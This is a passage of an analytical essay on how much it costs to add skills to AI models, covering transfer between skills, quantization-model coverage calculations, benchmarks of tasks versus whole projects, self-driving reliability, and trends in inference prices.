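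Transfer between skills affects how many a developer has to train separately. With 50 topics and 20 methods, there are 1,000 combinations. If methods carried over completely from one topic to another, a model that learned each of the 20 methods once could handle all 1,000. Transfer is never that complete, but a developer who chooses training material by method should need less of it than one who works through the topics.

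### More environments or more tasks

Developers can also try to encourage transfer by training on a wider variety of problems. *RLVE* (2025) tested this with environments that generate problems and check the answers automatically. The researchers trained four models on smaller and larger collections of these environments, then tested them on 50 environments left out of training. All four did better on the new environments after training on a larger collection. Even one environment can generate an unlimited number of problems, so more problems from the same environments weren't a substitute for more environments.

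Another experiment showed that variety could make up for having less data. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared two ways of training a model with 8 billion parameters. One used 25,000 real problems from programming contests, and the other 20,000 artificial problems spread over four environments. The artificial problems led to better results on mathematics, which neither set was meant to teach. They also helped the model solve more contest problems when it was allowed ten attempts at each.

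These findings favor the commenter's hypothesis, because each added environment helped with tasks outside the collection. But all the test environments in *RLVE* were problems that a computer can check, so the results provide little evidence about skills like negotiation or nursing. They also don't measure how much training a new skill takes. A model that scores higher on unfamiliar environments has a head start, but it may still need a lot of training to become reliable.

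*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean three different things: collecting more attempts at one benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules. It argues that agents trained in a narrow set of environments often fail badly when the rules change. A developer who pays for 300 tasks in one copy of Slack therefore gets much less variety than one who pays for 300 tasks spread across worlds with different rules.

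### Crashing waves and rising tides

If developers added skills one at a time, AI progress might be patchy across the economy, with sudden gains in the jobs they had just targeted. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 6,648 work tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations. The paper calls sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks "crashing waves" and gradual improvement on many tasks at once "rising tides". People with experience of the work rated answers from 41 models from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

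Overall, 60% of the answers reached that level. Success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. From mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to over 70%. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks and, with a few exceptions, across occupations.

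Task length mattered surprisingly little. A tenfold increase lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 in METR's data. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would therefore drop to about 53%, rather than 34%. Mertens and colleagues find that the task length for a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This sounds more dramatic than it is, because when success depends so little on length, even a tiny improvement in success rate increases that length a lot. They prefer to describe progress as a rise in success rate of 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

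The even improvement makes it less likely that models gain their skills entirely one by one. Developers probably didn't buy practice for farming, food preparation and building maintenance in the same year, in the right amounts to improve them all equally. It's more likely that some of the improvement came from better general reading, writing and reasoning. But we can't rule out on cost alone that developers bought each skill separately. At the earlier estimate of $80,000 to $900,000 per skill, all 6,648 would cost between about $530 million and $6 billion.

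The choice of tasks also favors transfer. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks where GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. This setup leaves out opening files, navigating unfamiliar software and going back and forth with colleagues, which is much of what developers buy RL environments to teach. A model that can write a good maintenance plan for a building it has never seen may still be unable to run the maintenance department.

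### What small networks show about learning in order

Nobody can list all the skills inside a commercial model, so it is hard to tell whether learning one makes the next easier. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, studied networks small enough that they could watch each skill develop. They noticed that a network often starts improving at one task just as it finishes learning another.

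Their Domino model is a simplified account of this. Some skills come up much more often in the training data than others. At first the most common skill produces the largest errors, so it determines nearly every change that training makes to the network. When the network has learned it, those errors disappear and the next most common skill takes over. If each skill needs the same time t₀ once its turn comes, then

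time to learn n skills = n × t₀

In this model, every skill takes the same amount of time to learn, although the network can't start the hundredth until it has learned the other 99.

The older quanta model, which Liu and colleagues use for comparison, assumes that a network learns all skills in parallel and that the time each takes is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the nth skill has a frequency proportional to 1/n², the tenth skill takes 100 times as long as the first. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in the network, partly determines which model is closer to the truth. When Liu and colleagues used a common optimizer to train a network on two tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other, the rarer task took only about twice as long to learn.

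In the Domino model, the order in which skills are learned depends only on how common they are, and no skill helps with another. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether skills can help each other. They gave a network strings of 32 bits and trained it on three tasks at once: whether the first two bits contained an odd number of ones, whether the next two did, and whether all four together did. Combining the answers to the first two tasks gives the answer to the third. The network began to learn the third task right after it had perfected the other two. When the researchers replaced the third task with the same question about four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later.

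This is a very clear case of transfer, because the two versions of the third task were equally hard to learn from scratch. The network learned one version sooner because it had already learned its parts. But Liu and colleagues designed the tasks to fit together, and the network had only 50 hidden units. It would take experiments on real jobs to find out whether processing an insurance claim breaks down into parts that a model has already learned from other work.

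### Uneven skills and the reach of transfer

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that AI's set of skills has never been fixed. It disputes the assumption some people make that AI will keep getting better at what it already does well, mainly coding and mathematics, but gain few new abilities. Five years ago, AI was almost useless in most of the areas where it is now impressive. In 2021 it couldn't do arithmetic reliably and could write only short snippets of working code. The simplest extrapolation is that AI will learn to do things it currently does badly.

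This is a good argument against treating AI's current weaknesses as permanent. It doesn't show how much new skills cost, because developers could have paid to add each of these abilities separately.

Uneven performance is better evidence that transfer is limited. If transfer were strong, a model that can solve hard mathematics problems should rarely fail at simple tasks. Yet GPT-5 always succeeded at some of METR's tasks and always failed at others of similar length. One forum participant observed that Google's Gemini 2.5, then among the best models at handling images, did worse than seven-year-olds on many simple visual tasks it hadn't been trained on.

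These gaps don't rule out transfer, because trained skills would be ahead of untrained ones even if training each skill improved all the others a little. Some of the unevenness may not come from differences in skill. Narayanan points out that mistakes do more harm in some jobs than in others. A research tool that drafts a report can be useful even if it gets some details wrong, while a shopping agent with the same error rate might buy the wrong thing.

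On whether the reach of transfer widens as models grow, the evidence is mixed:

- Hu and colleagues found the same limited transfer across the model sizes they studied.
- Mertens and colleagues found that models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks and only modestly on long ones.
- The efficiency advantage of larger models in Tan and colleagues' RL experiments eventually leveled off.
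- Shen and colleagues' finding that RL pays off more after more pretraining is the best sign that earlier training makes later training cheaper, though both kinds of training in their main experiment were about chess.

None of these experiments measured how the practice needed to learn a new skill changes as a model learns more skills. A reader of Patel's December essay suggested checking whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster. A developer could set aside 100 environments, train copies of a model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 others, and count the attempts each copy then needs to reach a fixed standard on the ones set aside. If the count fell by the same proportion with each tenfold increase, the practice needed for a new skill would be falling as a power law. If it stopped falling after 1,000 environments, each further skill would need about the same amount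 of practice. The leading AI companies probably own enough environments to run this test, but they publish little about what their models train on.

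## What would it cost to cover nearly every skill?

Transfer affects the cost of each new skill, but the total cost also depends on how many skills people need and how rarely they need most of them. If a few hundred skills made up 99% of all work, developers could pay to add them one by one and be nearly finished. But if work has a long tail of rare tasks that together make up a large share of it, covering the last few percent could cost more than covering everything before them.

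Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a way to calculate how much it would take to cover nearly every skill. Their quanta model, which Liu and colleagues compared with their Domino model, divides what a language model knows into separate pieces, or quanta, such as a fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. In this model, a network either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. They also assume that when skills are ranked from most to least used, their frequency falls as a power of their rank.

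### Coverage and the number of skills

Rank the skills from most to least used. The share of all use that falls on skill number k is

p_k = c × k^−(1+a)

The constant c makes the shares add up to 1, and the positive constant a sets how quickly skills become rare. (This a isn't the exponent in the scaling law.) If a = 1, frequency falls as 1/k², as in the earlier example of the quanta model.

A model that has learned the n most common skills still fails whenever someone needs one of the others. Adding up their shares gives approximately the area under the curve beyond n:

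uncovered share ≈ c × ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(1+a) dk = (c/a) × n^−a

So the uncovered share of use falls as n^−a.

The data requirement takes one more step. Suppose a model needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A collection of D examples contains about D × p_n examples of skill number n, so the model can learn that skill once D × p_n = τ. Solving for D gives

D = (τ/c) × n^(1+a)

By then the collection contains more than enough examples of every skill that is more common. Michaud and colleagues derive the same growth for a model that sees each example only once. They use the inverse relationship, mentioned earlier, between how often a skill appears and how long it takes to learn.

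Raising coverage by frequency from 90% to 99% cuts the uncovered share by a factor of ten. According to these formulas, that takes 10^(1/a) times as many skills and 10^(1 + 1/a) times as much data. The last two columns add the number of skills, assuming the list never ends.

| a | Increase in skills | Increase in data | Skills for 90% | Skills for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 100× | 6 | 61 |
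| 0.5 | 100× | 1,000× | 59 | 5,900 |
| 0.1 | 10^10× | 10^11× | 6 billion | 6 × 10^19 |

Everything depends on a. At a = 1 a developer could finish the job easily, while at a = 0.1 nobody ever could.

The bottom row also depends on the assumption that the list of skills is endless. Nobody has 6 × 10^19 separate skills to teach. If there are exactly one million skills and a is still 0.1, the model needs about 62,000 skills for 90% coverage and 730,000 for 99%. That is a 12-fold increase instead of a 10-billion-fold one, and the data requirement grows only about 15-fold. When a is small, an endless list puts most of the use on extremely rare skills, so cutting the list short removes most of that increase. Whether to count a million skills or an endless number depends partly on how finely someone divides them.

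### Two ways to count the cost

People often describe the requirements for full coverage as exponential, and in this model they are if coverage is counted in nines (90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three). Each additional nine multiplies the data requirement by the same factor, which is 1,000 if a = 0.5.

When progress is measured by the number of skills, n, the data needed grows as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential growth. With a = 0.5, doubling the number of skills takes about 2.8 times the data, and going from 1,000 skills to 1,001 takes 0.15% more. If each skill took twice as much data as the last, the 1,001st would need more than the first thousand together.

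This explains how two people can look at the same costs and disagree. A developer planning next year's purchases finds that each skill costs about the same as the previous one, while an employer who wants a system that almost never meets an unfamiliar request finds that each improvement in coverage costs many times as much as the last. The contrast is sharper when a is low, because the next skill is nearly as common as the one before and costs little more to add, but adds almost nothing to coverage.

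### Tests on toy tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on data they built to fit it. A network received a string of 100 bits and had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. The task had 500 versions, each with its own three bits, and a separate signal identified the version. The researchers made some versions much more common than others, with a = 0.4.

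The network learned individual versions abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while its average error fell smoothly. When the network was trained on fixed sets of examples, the number of versions it learned grew with the amount of data about as the formula predicts. This supports the link between data and skills, which matters most for cost.

The predicted error rates were less accurate. The theory predicted that, with fresh examples throughout, error would fall as training steps to the power −0.29, but it fell faster, as the power −0.45. At the measured rate, cutting error tenfold would take about 170 times as much training, compared with the predicted factor of roughly 3,000. One reason is that a version ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than the expected ten. The list also ended at 500, which probably helped for the same reason that a list of a million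 did above.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a harder version of the test. Its puzzles build on one another, so a network can reuse the answer to one in solving the next. The researchers let learning order depend on how often a skill comes up and on how difficult it is for a network that already has certain other skills. When they varied the size of the network, the slopes of the error curves came within 1.4% to 5.7% of the prediction. When they varied the data, the slopes were off by 9.9% to 26.7%, and they fitted only the middle part of each curve.

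Both experiments show that the mechanism can work, but the researchers put the power law into the data, so the results aren't evidence that ordinary language has the same structure.

### Tests on language models

For real text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of public language models trained on about 300 billion tokens. Across the six smaller models, the loss was proportional to model size to the power −0.083. If every skill takes up the same amount of space in a model, a would be this exponent without its minus sign, 0.083.

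They then tried to measure skill frequencies directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that called for similar changes to the model's parameters, on the theory that such tokens rely on the same skill. In one group, for example, the tokens continued a numerical sequence. Group size fell with rank to the power −1.24, which implies a = 0.24. The researchers considered this compatible with 0.083 because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the parity puzzles, where they knew the true power was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

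The margin of error in a is far too large for a cost estimate. Cutting the uncovered share tenfold takes about 15,000 times as many skills if a = 0.24, and about a trillion times as many if a = 0.083.

Most tokens also didn't fit the simple theory. The model's prediction of a given token usually improved at several model sizes, which suggests that predicting it takes many skills or that learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

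*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports parts of this picture. The researchers tracked how well models of up to 6 billion parameters predicted individual tokens in more than 110 training runs. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then stayed flat again. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, with many early and progressively fewer later. The researchers could use the timing of the drops to reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell. This is good evidence that a smooth curve can hide many small steps. But the study measures when a model learns to predict a token, which depends on the token's difficulty as well as its frequency.

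Another test concerns how model size and data work together. The usual scaling law adds a term for model size to a term for data, so it predicts that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in small and large models. If a model is learning skills, extra data should help a large model more, because a small one has no room for the additional skills. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two ideas using five model sizes and four amounts of text. Their version of the skill-based law is

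loss = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+a)))^a

where N is the number of parameters and U is the number of different tokens in the training text. Extra data did help the larger models more. The skill-based law missed the measured losses by 0.013 on average, against 0.027 for the usual law, even though it has one fewer constant to adjust. (These are root-mean-square errors.) A variant with an adjustable transition between the two limits did better still, at 0.008. It also gave the best predictions for the largest data set when the researchers fitted it only to the three smaller ones.

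The models were tiny by commercial standards, with at most 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million different training tokens. The good fit also doesn't prove that skills have power-law frequencies. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues in which the loss followed a power law even though the data, such as random walks on a network of points, had no obvious power law.

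If the theory is right, each of these measurements implies a value of a. Loss should fall with the amount of data D as D^(−a/(1+a)), so the exponent of 0.125 in Xu and colleagues' best fit implies a = 0.14. The last row applies the same conversion to the data exponent in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper.

| Measurement | Implied a | Skills for a tenfold cut | Data for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
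| Loss against model size, Pythia | 0.083 | 10^12× | 10^13× |
| Loss against data, Xu and colleagues | 0.14 | 10^7× | 10^8× |
| Sizes of token groups, Pythia | 0.24 | 15,000× | 150,000× |
| Loss against data, Chinchilla | 0.39 | 370× | 3,700× |

The estimates for data differ by a factor of more than a billion. They also describe text prediction, where a skill may be as small as knowing which word follows a rare surname. Running a payroll requires a different set of skills, with different frequencies. Nobody seems to have measured *a* for the tasks that employers pay for, so the long-tail argument currently has no reliable value to put into its formula.

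### Buying the rare examples

The formula for data assumes that a developer collects text or records without selecting for rare skills. Suppose a skill appears in one document out of ten million and a model needs 100 examples. The developer would have to collect a billion documents this way, but could instead pay a specialist to write the 100 examples.

If every skill has the same price, the total cost is that price times the number of skills bought. Cutting the uncovered share tenfold then multiplies the cost by 10^(1/a), compared with 10^(1 + 1/a) for gathering data at random. Buying skills directly therefore makes this multiplier ten times smaller, whatever the value of a. At a = 1, the cost rises tenfold instead of a hundredfold. At a = 0.1, with an endless list of skills, it rises by a factor of 10^10 instead of 10^11, which is still too large to be practical.

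The cost looks more manageable for the list of one million skills. At the earlier estimate of $80,000 to $900,000 per skill taught through RL, 90% coverage would cost $5 billion to $55 billion, and 99% would cost $58 billion to $660 billion. These figures don't account for transfer, which would lower them, or for changes in the skills, which would make developers pay to teach some of them again.

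A developer can select the most useful examples from material it already has, which is more targeted than random collection and cheaper than commissioning new work. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* cites 2022 work by Sorscher and colleagues in which careful selection beat power-law scaling, both in theory and in practice. Wang and colleagues got a smaller benefit by giving more weight to documents containing tokens that the model was about to learn, which made the loss fall 11% faster. However, selection can't help with a skill that nobody has recorded.

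In a small experiment, Minniti and colleagues trained a model to write numbers in English from only 300 examples, few of which had zeros in the middle, like 3002. The model got 62% of such numbers right. The researchers then wrote a short program for naming numbers and used its steps as additional training targets, which raised accuracy on these numbers to 89% without any more ordinary examples. This targeted teaching worked because someone could write down the whole procedure, which is rarely possible for negotiation or nursing.

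Even if a developer buys examples, some costs still grow with the number of skills covered. In Michaud and colleagues' model, each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, so a network with 100 times as many skills needs 100 times as many parameters. The larger network would cost more to run for every user, including those who need only the common skills. A developer could avoid some of this cost by keeping rare skills in separate, specialized networks.

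The price per skill may not stay flat either, since experts in rare skills can be hard to find. If the price of the skill at rank k grows as k^d, the total cost of n skills grows as n^(1+d). With d = 0.5, twice as many skills cost 2.8 times as much. Minniti and colleagues allow for a similar rise in the number of examples that later skills require. In both cases, the total cost is still a power of the number of skills.

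### When each skill would cost a multiple of the last

For cost to grow exponentially with the number of skills, each added skill has to multiply something, which could be the number of skill combinations. Ten basic skills have 1,023 possible combinations, counting each skill by itself. Twenty have about a million, and thirty have about a billion. If a model had to practice each combination separately, every new basic skill would roughly double the amount of practice.

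Work probably doesn't require every combination of skills, because most tasks combine only a few at a time. The number of pairs grows as the square of the number of basic skills, not exponentially, so a thousand basic skills form about 500,000 pairs. Models may not need to practice every pair, either. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the quantization model for treating skills as independent additions and largely ignoring how they combine. It cites a theoretical result by Arora and Goyal that as a model's loss falls, it improves at individual skills and at groups of skills together. If that holds for work as well as for text, models will learn many combinations by learning the individual skills. If it fails for long projects, teaching models to combine skills could cost more than teaching the skills themselves.

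The data needed for each new skill could also grow exponentially if skill frequencies fall faster than a power law. Suppose each skill comes up half as often as the last, so the data needed to meet the next one doubles every time. Four skills then cover more than 90% of use, seven cover 99% and ten cover 99.9%. Each additional nine takes only about three more skills and ten times the data. Nearly full coverage is easy to reach in this example because the skills that need the most data are ones that almost nobody uses. A developer should be more worried by a power law with a small a, where each skill needs a manageable amount of data but the list of skills is very long.

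### Jobs as bundles of tasks

So far, coverage has meant the share of separate tasks that a system can do. An employer who wants to replace a whole job needs a system that can do all of its tasks. If a job consists of 20 tasks and the system covers each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance that it covers them all is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

To have a 90% chance of covering the whole job, an AI system must cover about 99.5% of individual tasks. The uncovered share has to fall nearly tenfold, from 5% to about 0.5%. With a = 0.5, that takes about 90 times as many skills.

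This calculation resembles the earlier one about a chain of steps, but it concerns which tasks a system can do rather than how often it makes mistakes on them. Real systems lack some skills and also make mistakes when using the ones they have.

The 36% figure depends heavily on the assumption that missing tasks are spread independently across jobs. With the same coverage of tasks, a system could do 95% of jobs completely if the missing tasks all belonged to the same few jobs, but none if every job contained exactly one missing task. Tasks within a job often rely on similar skills, so the true figure is probably above 36%. However, many jobs may share a task the system can't do, such as calming an angry customer, which would lower the figure.

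A system that covers only part of a job is still useful, because a person can do the remaining tasks. If one person can do the leftover tasks from ten jobs, the employer has automated most of the work even though no job is fully automated. Covering whole jobs matters most when handing work between the system and a person takes longer than doing it.

### Separate tasks and whole projects

Two benchmarks launched in autumn 2025 illustrate the difference. For GDPval, OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch. The graders rated its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons on a public set of 220 tasks.

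The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The median project took the freelancer about 11 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. When the index launched, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

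If each freelance project consisted of five independent tasks like those in GDPval, that would explain the gap, since 0.476^5 is about 0.024. This explanation is doubtful because the two benchmarks tested different agents, and many freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional models, which GDPval's mostly document-based tasks need much less often. A project's parts also have to work together. The scores date from the benchmarks' launches, so they are better evidence of the gap between performance on separate tasks and on whole projects than of what models can do now.

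### The long tail on the road

Self-driving cars are the best-known attempt to cover a long tail of rare situations. Most driving is routine, but a car must also handle a mattress on the highway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Andrej Karpathy, who led AI at Tesla for five years, told Dwarkesh Patel that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and he estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines while he was there.

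This claim is much more optimistic than the quantization model, though people usually quote it as a warning. If each nine takes the same work, reaching five nines takes five times as much work as reaching one. In the quantization model with a = 0.5, the same improvement would take 10^12 times the data. Both claims could be true if "work" means years of effort by an engineering team, because the team's computers and its supply of recorded driving may grow exponentially over those years.

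Waymo's record provides a rough check on Karpathy's estimate for Tesla. Companies testing self-driving cars in California have to report how often a human driver takes over. Waymo's reported distance between such events rose from about 1,200 miles in its first filing, which covered the period to November 2015, to about 30,000 miles in 2020. This 24-fold improvement amounts to 1.4 nines in roughly five years, which is somewhat slower than Karpathy's estimate. The distance grew fourfold in the first year and sixfold over the next four.

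In 2021 the distance fell to about 8,000 miles, as Waymo expanded its testing in San Francisco. Dense city streets present more unusual situations than suburban roads, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse. Companies also have some freedom over which events they report. The filings are consistent with each nine taking a similar amount of time, at least while the roads stay the same, but they can't show whether each took a similar amount of work.

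In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in only part of the Phoenix area, on streets it had chosen and mapped in advance. When a car's software can't determine what to do, it can request advice from a remote employee. Software companies can limit their coverage in the same way. The help desk in the earlier example could let a model answer the ten most common kinds of request and pass the rest to its staff, as long as the model can identify which requests it shouldn't answer.

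## Do falling prices outrun the rising cost of new skills?

The estimate of $58 billion to $660 billion for covering nearly all of a million skills is based on constant prices, which are unlikely. Once a model has a skill, using it gets cheaper every year. But new skills usually appear first in models that cost more to run than their predecessors and far more to train. Optimists and skeptics can both be right, because optimists tend to cite the price of existing capabilities, while skeptics cite the cost of the best model available.

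### The price of an existing capability

In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. The price fell 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI fitted a curve through the cheapest models that matched GPT-4 on these questions and estimated that the price fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks, its estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score a model had to match. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines came in the last year of its data and may not continue.

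A price per token can mislead, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark, and fitted

log(cost of the run) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × t

Here logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer and t is time in years. At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−b₂) each year. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on practice papers for the AIME mathematics competition. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was a 4.7-fold fall, but it was based on so few models that the true cost could have risen.

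Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's: they counted tokens, started in April 2024 instead of the early years, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. The cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, so a capability may get cheaper very quickly when it is new and more slowly later.

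Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much smaller decline by looking at the whole market instead of the cheapest models. The method, which statisticians also use for computers, separates price changes from quality changes:

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + δ_t

Capability is measured on a scale fitted to many benchmarks, and δ_t is the effect of month t. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average listed price rose by 0.07 a year in natural logarithms. The models on sale also improved, and their added capability was worth 0.58 a year in the same units. The price of a given capability therefore fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%), since e^(−0.51) is 0.60.

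This figure depends on the spacing of the capability scale, which has no natural unit. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated decline shrank. Zhu handled measurement error in three ways, with and without those benchmarks, and the estimated decline ranged from 29% to 59% a year. Versions of the index covering longer periods gave declines of 21% to 27%, with uncertainty intervals that include zero. Half of the decline in the main estimate came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. There was no decline from January to July 2026.

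Buyers care most about the price of a finished task, but Zhu can't tell whether that price rose or fell. The log price falls by 0.48 a year in one series and rises by 0.31 and 0.79 in two others, and all three intervals include zero. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. The paper's first version reported a per-task result, which Zhu has withdrawn.

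Tracking the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI find that the cost per task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data can't confirm or refute this because they include only 14 of the 87 models Emberson and Roodman used.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | 2021 to 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
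| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to complete tasks at a fixed level | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

### What the newest skills cost to use

Cheap models bring down the typical price without making the best models cheap. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But input prices in its data range from $0.01 for Liquid's small models to $150 for OpenAI's o1-pro.

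The cost of running the best model on a benchmark has been rising, by an estimated 3-fold to 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks Gundlach and colleagues studied. This cost can rise even while the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, a new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The estimated growth rates are rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

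The two trends determine how quickly new skills become affordable. Suppose the best model can do a new kind of task for $1,000, and the price of a fixed capability falls sevenfold a year. After two years the task costs about $20. If frontier costs grow fivefold a year, next year's new skill starts at $5,000 and takes 2.8 years to reach $20. So skills that first appear a year apart become affordable 1.8 years apart.

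In general, if existing capabilities get cheaper by a factor f each year and frontier costs grow by a factor g, progress on a fixed budget relative to progress at the frontier is

ln f / (ln f + ln g)

With f between 5 and 10 and g between 3 and 18, affordable capability advances between 36% and 68% as fast as the frontier. Ordinary users can keep gaining skills even when prices fall more slowly than frontier costs rise. If the two rates are equal, users gain skills half as fast as the frontier advances.

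This calculation assumes steady rates, but progress varies by benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that record scores improved 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost, and progress on small budgets had largely stalled. The gap was only 12% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on AIME. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved scores on those two benchmarks without raising running costs as much. On AIME, a $0.10 run could match what a $1 run had achieved about three months earlier.

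### Whether agents are getting cheaper than people

Ord, in *The Scaling Series*, asks whether the growth in METR's time horizons also reflects growing expenditure. To compare an AI agent with an employee, one can divide what the agent costs by the human time that its work replaces:

hourly cost = cost of the agent's attempt / hours the task would take a person

If an agent costs $60 to run on a task that would take a person three hours, it costs $20 per hour of human work. Suppose a later agent can do 12-hour tasks at $600 each. Its horizon is four times as long, but its hourly cost has risen to $50. Half the attempts fail at the 50% horizon, so a finished task costs about twice as much as an attempt, plus whatever an employer spends finding the failures.

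Ord points out that the hourly cost stays the same if task length and the cost of running agents both triple each year. If costs grow faster than that, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they set new records.

He has reason to suspect that costs are growing rapidly. Over about seven years, models' parameter counts grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they used per task grew about 100,000-fold. The product of the two, a rough measure of computation per task, rose 400-million-fold. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks models can complete by how long they take humans, grew about 8,000-fold over seven years at their long-run rate. Computation per hour of human work therefore rose about 50,000-fold.

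The cost in dollars rose less, because chips got cheaper and many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Early models cost almost nothing to run, so even an enormous increase can leave agents cheaper than people. The hourly cost therefore matters more than how much it has grown.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimates don't settle whether the hourly cost is rising. Time horizons have grown 3.6-fold a year in the long run and about eightfold a year recently. If the cost of METR's tasks grew at the rates found on the three benchmarks, the yearly change in hourly cost could be anywhere between a fall of about 60% and a fivefold rise. Longer tasks probably also require more tokens than the benchmarks' fixed questions.

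The share of METR's trend that comes from higher spending depends partly on which benchmark its tasks resemble. Spending explains little of the trend if the tasks behave like SWE-bench Verified, where records improved only 12% faster than cost-adjusted scores, and about a third if they behave like GPQA Diamond. METR's tasks are mostly in software, which suggests the smaller share, but the SWE-bench estimate is based on only five record-setting models.

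The usual reply to Ord is that an agent too expensive today may be affordable next year. That reply works for skills that models already have. But someone extrapolating METR's chart to predict when AI will replace employees should use the growth rate of affordable capability, which is slower than that of record results. Ord also notes that AI companies can't recover high running costs by selling more, as they can with training costs.

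### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Cheaper inference lowers the cost of using a skill, but only part of the cost of adding one. RL consists largely of running a model on practice tasks, and falling prices reduce that part. Erdil and colleagues estimated that each RL task takes $2,400 of compute. At a tenth of the price per token, that would fall to $240, provided the model's attempts didn't become longer or more numerous. The cost of paying people to write the tasks and graders won't fall nearly as fast.

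Better algorithms, including better training methods and model designs, can reduce the compute needed to train and run models. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collect estimates of how quickly this happens. The last column converts each doubling time to a yearly efficiency gain.

| What researchers measured | Time for efficiency to double | Gain per year |
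|---|---|---|
| Training image-recognition models, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Training language models, 2012 to 2023 | 8 months (5 to 14) | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Training translation models | 4 to 6 months | 4-fold to 8-fold |
| Cost of running language models since late 2021 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| Training models to play the video game Dota | 25 days | 25,000-fold |

The Dota figure is misleading as a yearly rate because it comes from a short burst of improvement. The two figures for language models differ partly because the training estimate leaves out improvements after pretraining, such as better prompting and fine-tuning. Individual improvements of this kind often save more than fivefold in a particular field, and occasionally about 100-fold. The running-cost estimate is too high because it includes cheaper chips and lower profit margins as well as better algorithms.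 As a compromise, Eth and Davidson choose a doubling time of six months, or fourfold growth a year.

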